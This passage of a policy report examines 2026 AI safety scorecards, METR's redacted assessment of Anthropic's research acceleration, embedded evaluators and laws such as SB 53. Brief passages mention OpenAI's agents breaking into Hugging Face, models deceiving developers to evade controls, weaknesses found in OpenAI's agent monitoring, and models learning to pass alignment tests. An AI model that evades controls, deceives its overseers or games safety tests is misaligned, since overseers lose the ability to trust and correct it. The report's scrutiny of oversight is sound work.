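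The agreement about the leaders is also weaker evidence than it looks. The AI Safety Index's four framework indicators have the same names as SaferAI's four areas, so the two sets of graders were probably looking for similar things. All three studies favour companies that publish a lot, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

Both companies also build some of the strongest models, but this is weak evidence that safeguards help innovation, because a company near the frontier has more tests of dangerous abilities to report and can afford more people to write the reports.

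#### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The graders disagree on whether Google DeepMind or Meta ranks higher. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead, while the AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead overall. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they graded only the text of the frameworks, in which Meta described possible disasters in more detail and Google DeepMind more often left itself discretion. The other two scorecards also considered areas such as safety research, where Google DeepMind does better.

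A one-point lead is also small enough that it could easily come from differences between graders. If all 65 criteria had counted equally, raising Google DeepMind from 25% to 50% on three of them would have closed it.

The gap is wider for xAI. Its framework scored only slightly below the median, and Stelling and colleagues considered its five-step account of how AI could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon the best in the industry. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers looked beyond the text and gave the company an F because they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

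### The limits of grading from public documents

A company can raise its score just by writing more. In the SaferAI study, Amazon got the highest mark for security measures, 74%, after describing them over nearly three pages and naming its encryption standards. Naver described none and got zero, and it would have got zero even if its security were excellent.

Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices companies should document publicly, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a promise they have never seen. On that view, a low score reflects a fault in the framework even if the company is careful in private. This is a good defence of using the scores to grade accountability, but they still do not measure safety.

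Companies can also make promises they do not expect to have to keep. Stelling and colleagues consider Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta the five leading developers, but on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside that group. The leaders might learn from these companies, but a strict rule for extremely dangerous models is also easier to publish when a company is unlikely to build one soon.

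#### Borrowed standards and differing graders

Standards from aviation and nuclear power may not suit AI. An airline can estimate the risk of a crash from millions of earlier flights, but an AI company has no comparable record of models escaping control. If SaferAI's graders ask for the probability of such a disaster, a company may have to either accept a low score or give a number that is largely guesswork.

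Stelling and colleagues describe their standard as aspirational and accept that good risk management for AI may require methods that do not exist yet. They argue that regulators and investors may nonetheless expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. The possible lack of methods is a fairly strong objection to applying the standard to numerical risk estimates, but a weak one to applying it to governance, since an AI company can appoint an internal auditor without any new science.

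Careful graders can disagree about the same text. In the White House study, two researchers independently scored all 480 company-requirement pairs and agreed on 75.6% of them. If each had said yes about half the time, they would have agreed on about 50% by chance, which would put their actual agreement about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. They resolved the differences through discussion and published the reasons for each score so that readers can check the scoring.

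SaferAI's team did much the same, but the AI Safety Index keeps each expert's grades confidential. An average of C could mean that all seven experts thought a company was mediocre, or that some gave it high grades and others low ones.

#### Whether a framework changed a release

None of these studies measures whether a framework delayed, changed or stopped a release, because public documents rarely show what the company would have done without the framework. Assessors who work inside a company have a better chance of finding out.

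The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's pauses that summer and Anthropic's measures in November. OpenAI's grade fell just before the company made some of the year's most costly safety decisions, so the new grade reflects none of them.

Bengio and colleagues are more cautious than the graders, judging in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that the effectiveness of safety frameworks is still uncertain. This is probably the fairest reading of the scorecards too, since a score shows whether a company's promises exist and are specific, but not whether its models are safe.

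An episode at xAI comes closest to testing a framework against a release. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The company released it without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had promised to share such results. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. A draft does not bind a company, and xAI may have decided that the thresholds were badly chosen. But critics would expect this order of events from a company that drops a rule once a model has crossed it.

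## Audits, inside access and law

Graders who work from public documents see only what a company chose to publish. An evaluator inside the company can ask for the figures behind a claim, and a regulator can fine the company for hiding a problem. Inside evaluation and regulation both expanded in 2026. The most detailed result so far is about how fast Anthropic is improving its models, although most of the evidence for it is still secret.

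### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. The team also saw internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing and staff numbers, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

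METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

#### How METR measured the speed-up

METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For unreleased models, METR could use the date most employees got access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times.

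| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis with other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions. The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

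The overall judgement also covers only "well-specified" tasks, whose results a program or another model can grade. An AI that gets much better at fixing known software bugs may improve more slowly at deciding which research project is worth a year's work.

#### How much of it was due to AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that AI had led them to try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

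The 80% applies to the increase in speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then multiply progress by about 1.7, the same factor that the AI Futures Project calculated from METR's estimate.

Anthropic's employees gave a much larger figure in informal Slack polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how both figures could be roughly right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

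Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If better methods normally supply between half and two-thirds of the progress, they must arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, assuming compute grows at its usual rate. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, output grows with the square root of the work if computing stays the same, so finding methods three times as fast takes nine times as much work. Cotra estimates that 4 to 9 times as much work is needed, then raises the estimate to perhaps 10 because the easiest ideas run out sooner. The match with the poll is encouraging but weak evidence, since people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

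#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. METR wrote that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check that conclusion.

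Anthropic said that the redactions protected information that could speed up its competitors. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. The justification is plausible, since a graph showing which training method had worked best could be worth a great deal to a rival, and publishing it might accelerate the whole field. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR acknowledged this, and said that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

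An earlier METR project suggests that companies may be more willing to share evidence about danger than about speed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

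### Faster progress with more safeguards

In the year that METR examined, Anthropic's progress sped up while it released a model with very broad misuse filters, moved staff to safety work and began publishing risk reports. A company can therefore add safeguards and still become faster than it was before, but this doesn't show whether the safeguards held Anthropic back. If they took a tenth of its research speed, it would have been moving at about 2.2 times its old pace without them, rather than about 2. METR could not have detected that difference, because its estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

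METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this part midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. The check would have come closer to an answer but not settled the matter, because some safety work also makes models more useful. It would have given outsiders a first measure of how much computing Anthropic gives up for safety, which they still lack.

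#### The August risk report

METR also compared what Anthropic had told the public with what the company knew internally. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) described the public version of Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where its central estimate of the speed-up factor was just below 2. It thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

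Both versions can be defended as accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader of the public one could easily have imagined a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

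METR had publicly criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, three months before Anthropic published the August report. METR (2026) found that the earlier report, published in February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A survey of how staff used the models was too small and its questions were too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

#### Anthropic's own threshold

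The number 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses it to define a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Cotra read METR's findings as a sign that the company had already crossed the threshold.

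At the start of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. Anthropic could therefore accept that it was over the threshold without accepting METR's suggestion that it might have been over it since July.

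Under the policy, this triggers the promises about "highly capable" models, including the promise to delay if Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. Twenty days later, Amodei announced the pretraining delay. The timing is consistent with the threshold having worked, although Amodei called the delay a precaution.

### Evaluators inside companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works within a company and has access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools. Their access overlapped with only the last two weeks of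 the acceleration study, so later assessments may go deeper.

According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis but can require redactions of some sensitive information. The acceleration study was an early indication of how extensive redactions can be under similar terms. METR could publish its conclusion and say where something important was missing, which would at least make it hard for Anthropic to hide an unwelcome finding.

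Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they assess. Accenture is less clearly independent than METR because it earns money when its clients adopt Anthropic's models. In December 2025, Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude.

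OpenAI has gone less far in public. In September, Altman supported the idea of giving evaluators employee-like access. Bot Mutiny reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had already spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in how it monitored its own agents. They found several in the system as it stood up to 21 July. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its working systems, but METR had not verified this. The exercise shows what inside access can add, because no published framework would have revealed whether the monitors worked.

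#### The White House accord

Companies also made a joint pledge in September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and Amodei writes that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to those Anthropic had taken.

A company could claim to have kept a promise to partner with an evaluator by giving six people desks and internal accounts for a year, or by giving one consultant a finished model for a week. Because the accord is a pledge and not a statute, a company that ignored it would not face a fine. Chan and Huamani note that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Competitors and journalists may notice if a signatory has no evaluator, but they would find it much harder to notice that an evaluator had seen too little.

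#### What evaluators should check

Even an evaluator with full access needs a standard to apply. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against detailed rules, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI safety has no equivalent. Companies rarely make clearly verifiable claims about risk. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned to pass it in training.

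Cotra concludes that the evidence itself should be public, because researchers cannot develop good standards if they have to rely on private judgements. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic's redactions are difficult to reconcile with either point. One compromise would be to let several independent groups see the same secret evidence and publish their conclusions separately. If they disagreed, outsiders would know that the evidence was less clear than any one group made it sound.

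Congress could obtain more evidence, since it can demand documents that a company would prefer to keep private. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full METR report. This would let lawmakers see the evidence without necessarily giving it to competitors.

### How law turns a pledge into a duty

A company that breaks its own voluntary safety framework risks embarrassment. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have added legal consequences, mostly by requiring companies to write a framework, publish information about it and report serious incidents.

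| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| For the public | The framework, and a report on each new frontier model | A framework similar to California's | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed |
| For officials | Incidents, usually within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | Incidents within 72 hours | Full framework and model reports, and incidents within 2 to 15 days |
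| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

#### California and New York

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must explain in its framework how it sets thresholds, assesses catastrophic risks and protects model weights. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

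SB 53 does not set a standard for how strict a framework must be. A company that fails to follow its own framework commits a civil violation, for which the state's attorney general can seek a fine. The company also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. It may still change or withdraw its commitments, provided that it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

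Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries, which the public cannot request, contain some of the most useful information because they give officials a view of internal deployment that release dates don't provide.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, an incident counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured no one when they broke into Hugging Face, so under these definitions it is debatable whether the company had to report the year's best-known AI security incident.

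New York's law was originally much stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The final law also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

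#### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

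Signatories promise to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which is closer to a duty to pause than anything in SB 53. However, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the view of the European Commission's AI Office. The Office sees the full framework and a report on each model, so it can at least ask why a company considers a risk acceptable.

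The maximum fines also differ widely. California's SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at $1 million, which is roughly eight minutes of sales for Anthropic at its third-quarter 2026 revenue of about $185 million a day. In the EU, a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million. A delay of several weeks would cost a leading developer far more than $1 million, so SB 53 can probably deter a company only through publicity or through fines for many violations at once.

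#### The first complaint

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity. The group argued that, under OpenAI's own framework, this rating required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that had High cybersecurity ability and could also act on their own for long periods. The attorney general's office told Fortune it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the complaint did not settle which reading was correct.

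The complaint at least forced OpenAI to explain what its rule meant. Before SB 53, it could have ignored such an accusation at little risk. But the explanation came after OpenAI had released the model, when it had a strong incentive to prefer the more lenient reading. There is little other enforcement to judge by, because New York's law has not yet taken effect and the Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August.

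#### Does liability lead to weaker frameworks?

A company that can be fined for breaking its safety framework has a reason to promise less. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's defence relied on the ambiguity in its framework. Lawyers who read about the case would probably advise other companies to use weaker wording, such as "may" instead of "will".

The timing of the changes only partly fits this theory. xAI and Google DeepMind made some of their wording vaguer in August and September 2025, when SB 53 was still a bill, though they may have been preparing for it or for the EU's new duties. Anthropic's change looks more suspicious because it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

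Anthropic's documents provide a better test of whether liability is the main reason for weak promises. In December 2025, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. If liability were the main reason, Anthropic should then have felt free to keep the voluntary policy ambitious. It weakened the policy anyway, citing ambiguous thresholds, politics and competitors. Some legal risk remained, since a misleading statement in a voluntary document can also bring legal trouble. Still, fear of being overtaken explains why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause better than fear of a $1 million fine does.

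Liability may have a larger effect on where companies put their promises. A company can limit the document that the state enforces to modest commitments and put bolder ones in an unenforced document. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by setting a minimum standard for what frameworks contain, which would also give companies less to gain from being vague.

### Amodei's proposals and the objections

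In the November essay, Amodei outlined five principles for federal law:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Companies would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people.
5. The law would help to pace progress at the frontier as a whole.

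The plan includes the waiting period of 60 to 90 days and would let the government block risky training. The first three principles would mostly make existing practices mandatory. The other two go well beyond SB 53, which does not limit how fast a company may advance.

#### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes an industry that turns regulation to its own advantage. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation usually works this way, because a few companies with a lot at stake will lobby harder than millions of consumers who each have little to lose. Sacks had already accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in October 2025.

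Rules can entrench the leading companies. If evaluators, audits and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be about 3% of revenue for a company that earns $600 million, but only 0.03% for one that earns $60 billion. The leaders would also have more influence over the standards, because they employ many of the people who understand the technology.

Amodei answered in 2025 that Anthropic had supported SB 53 even though it exempts companies with under $500 million in revenue, and that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. His answer addresses the smallest companies but not a mid-sized rival just above the limit. Lawmakers could help such a rival by funding evaluators through a levy proportional to revenue.

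The two halves of Amodei's plan would also affect competition differently. Paperwork burdens smaller developers most, whereas a limit that applies only to much stronger models would hold back the leaders first and give others time to catch up. If Anthropic wanted only to protect its position, it would have little reason to propose such a limit. A waiting period for every developer would suit it better, because everyone would slow down and Anthropic might keep its lead. Whether the charge of self-interest is fair therefore depends heavily on how the final law defines the models it covers.

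A proposal that serves a company's interests can still reduce risk. Airlines and their passengers both gain when safety rules keep careless competitors out. The capture argument is a good reason to have people outside the industry write the details, but it has little bearing on whether a speed limit would work.

#### Too little delay

Others object that the plan is too weak, since a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months in Gould and Bostock's simulations. Mowshowitz, who thinks very fast progress would probably end in disaster, notes that governments could stop the companies altogether or the companies could choose to stop.

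Amodei replies that authoritarian states might get ahead during a general pause, but that depends on how far behind they are. If they were two years behind, the United States could slow down by a year and keep its lead. Under Amodei's plan, a government with the power to block training could also impose a delay much longer than the waiting period on a model it considered dangerous.

That power would be of little use without good information. METR needed eleven weeks and Anthropic's cooperation to estimate how much the company had sped up, and its estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. An official deciding whether to block a training run would face a harder judgment, probably with less time, and would need a legal right to see the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.
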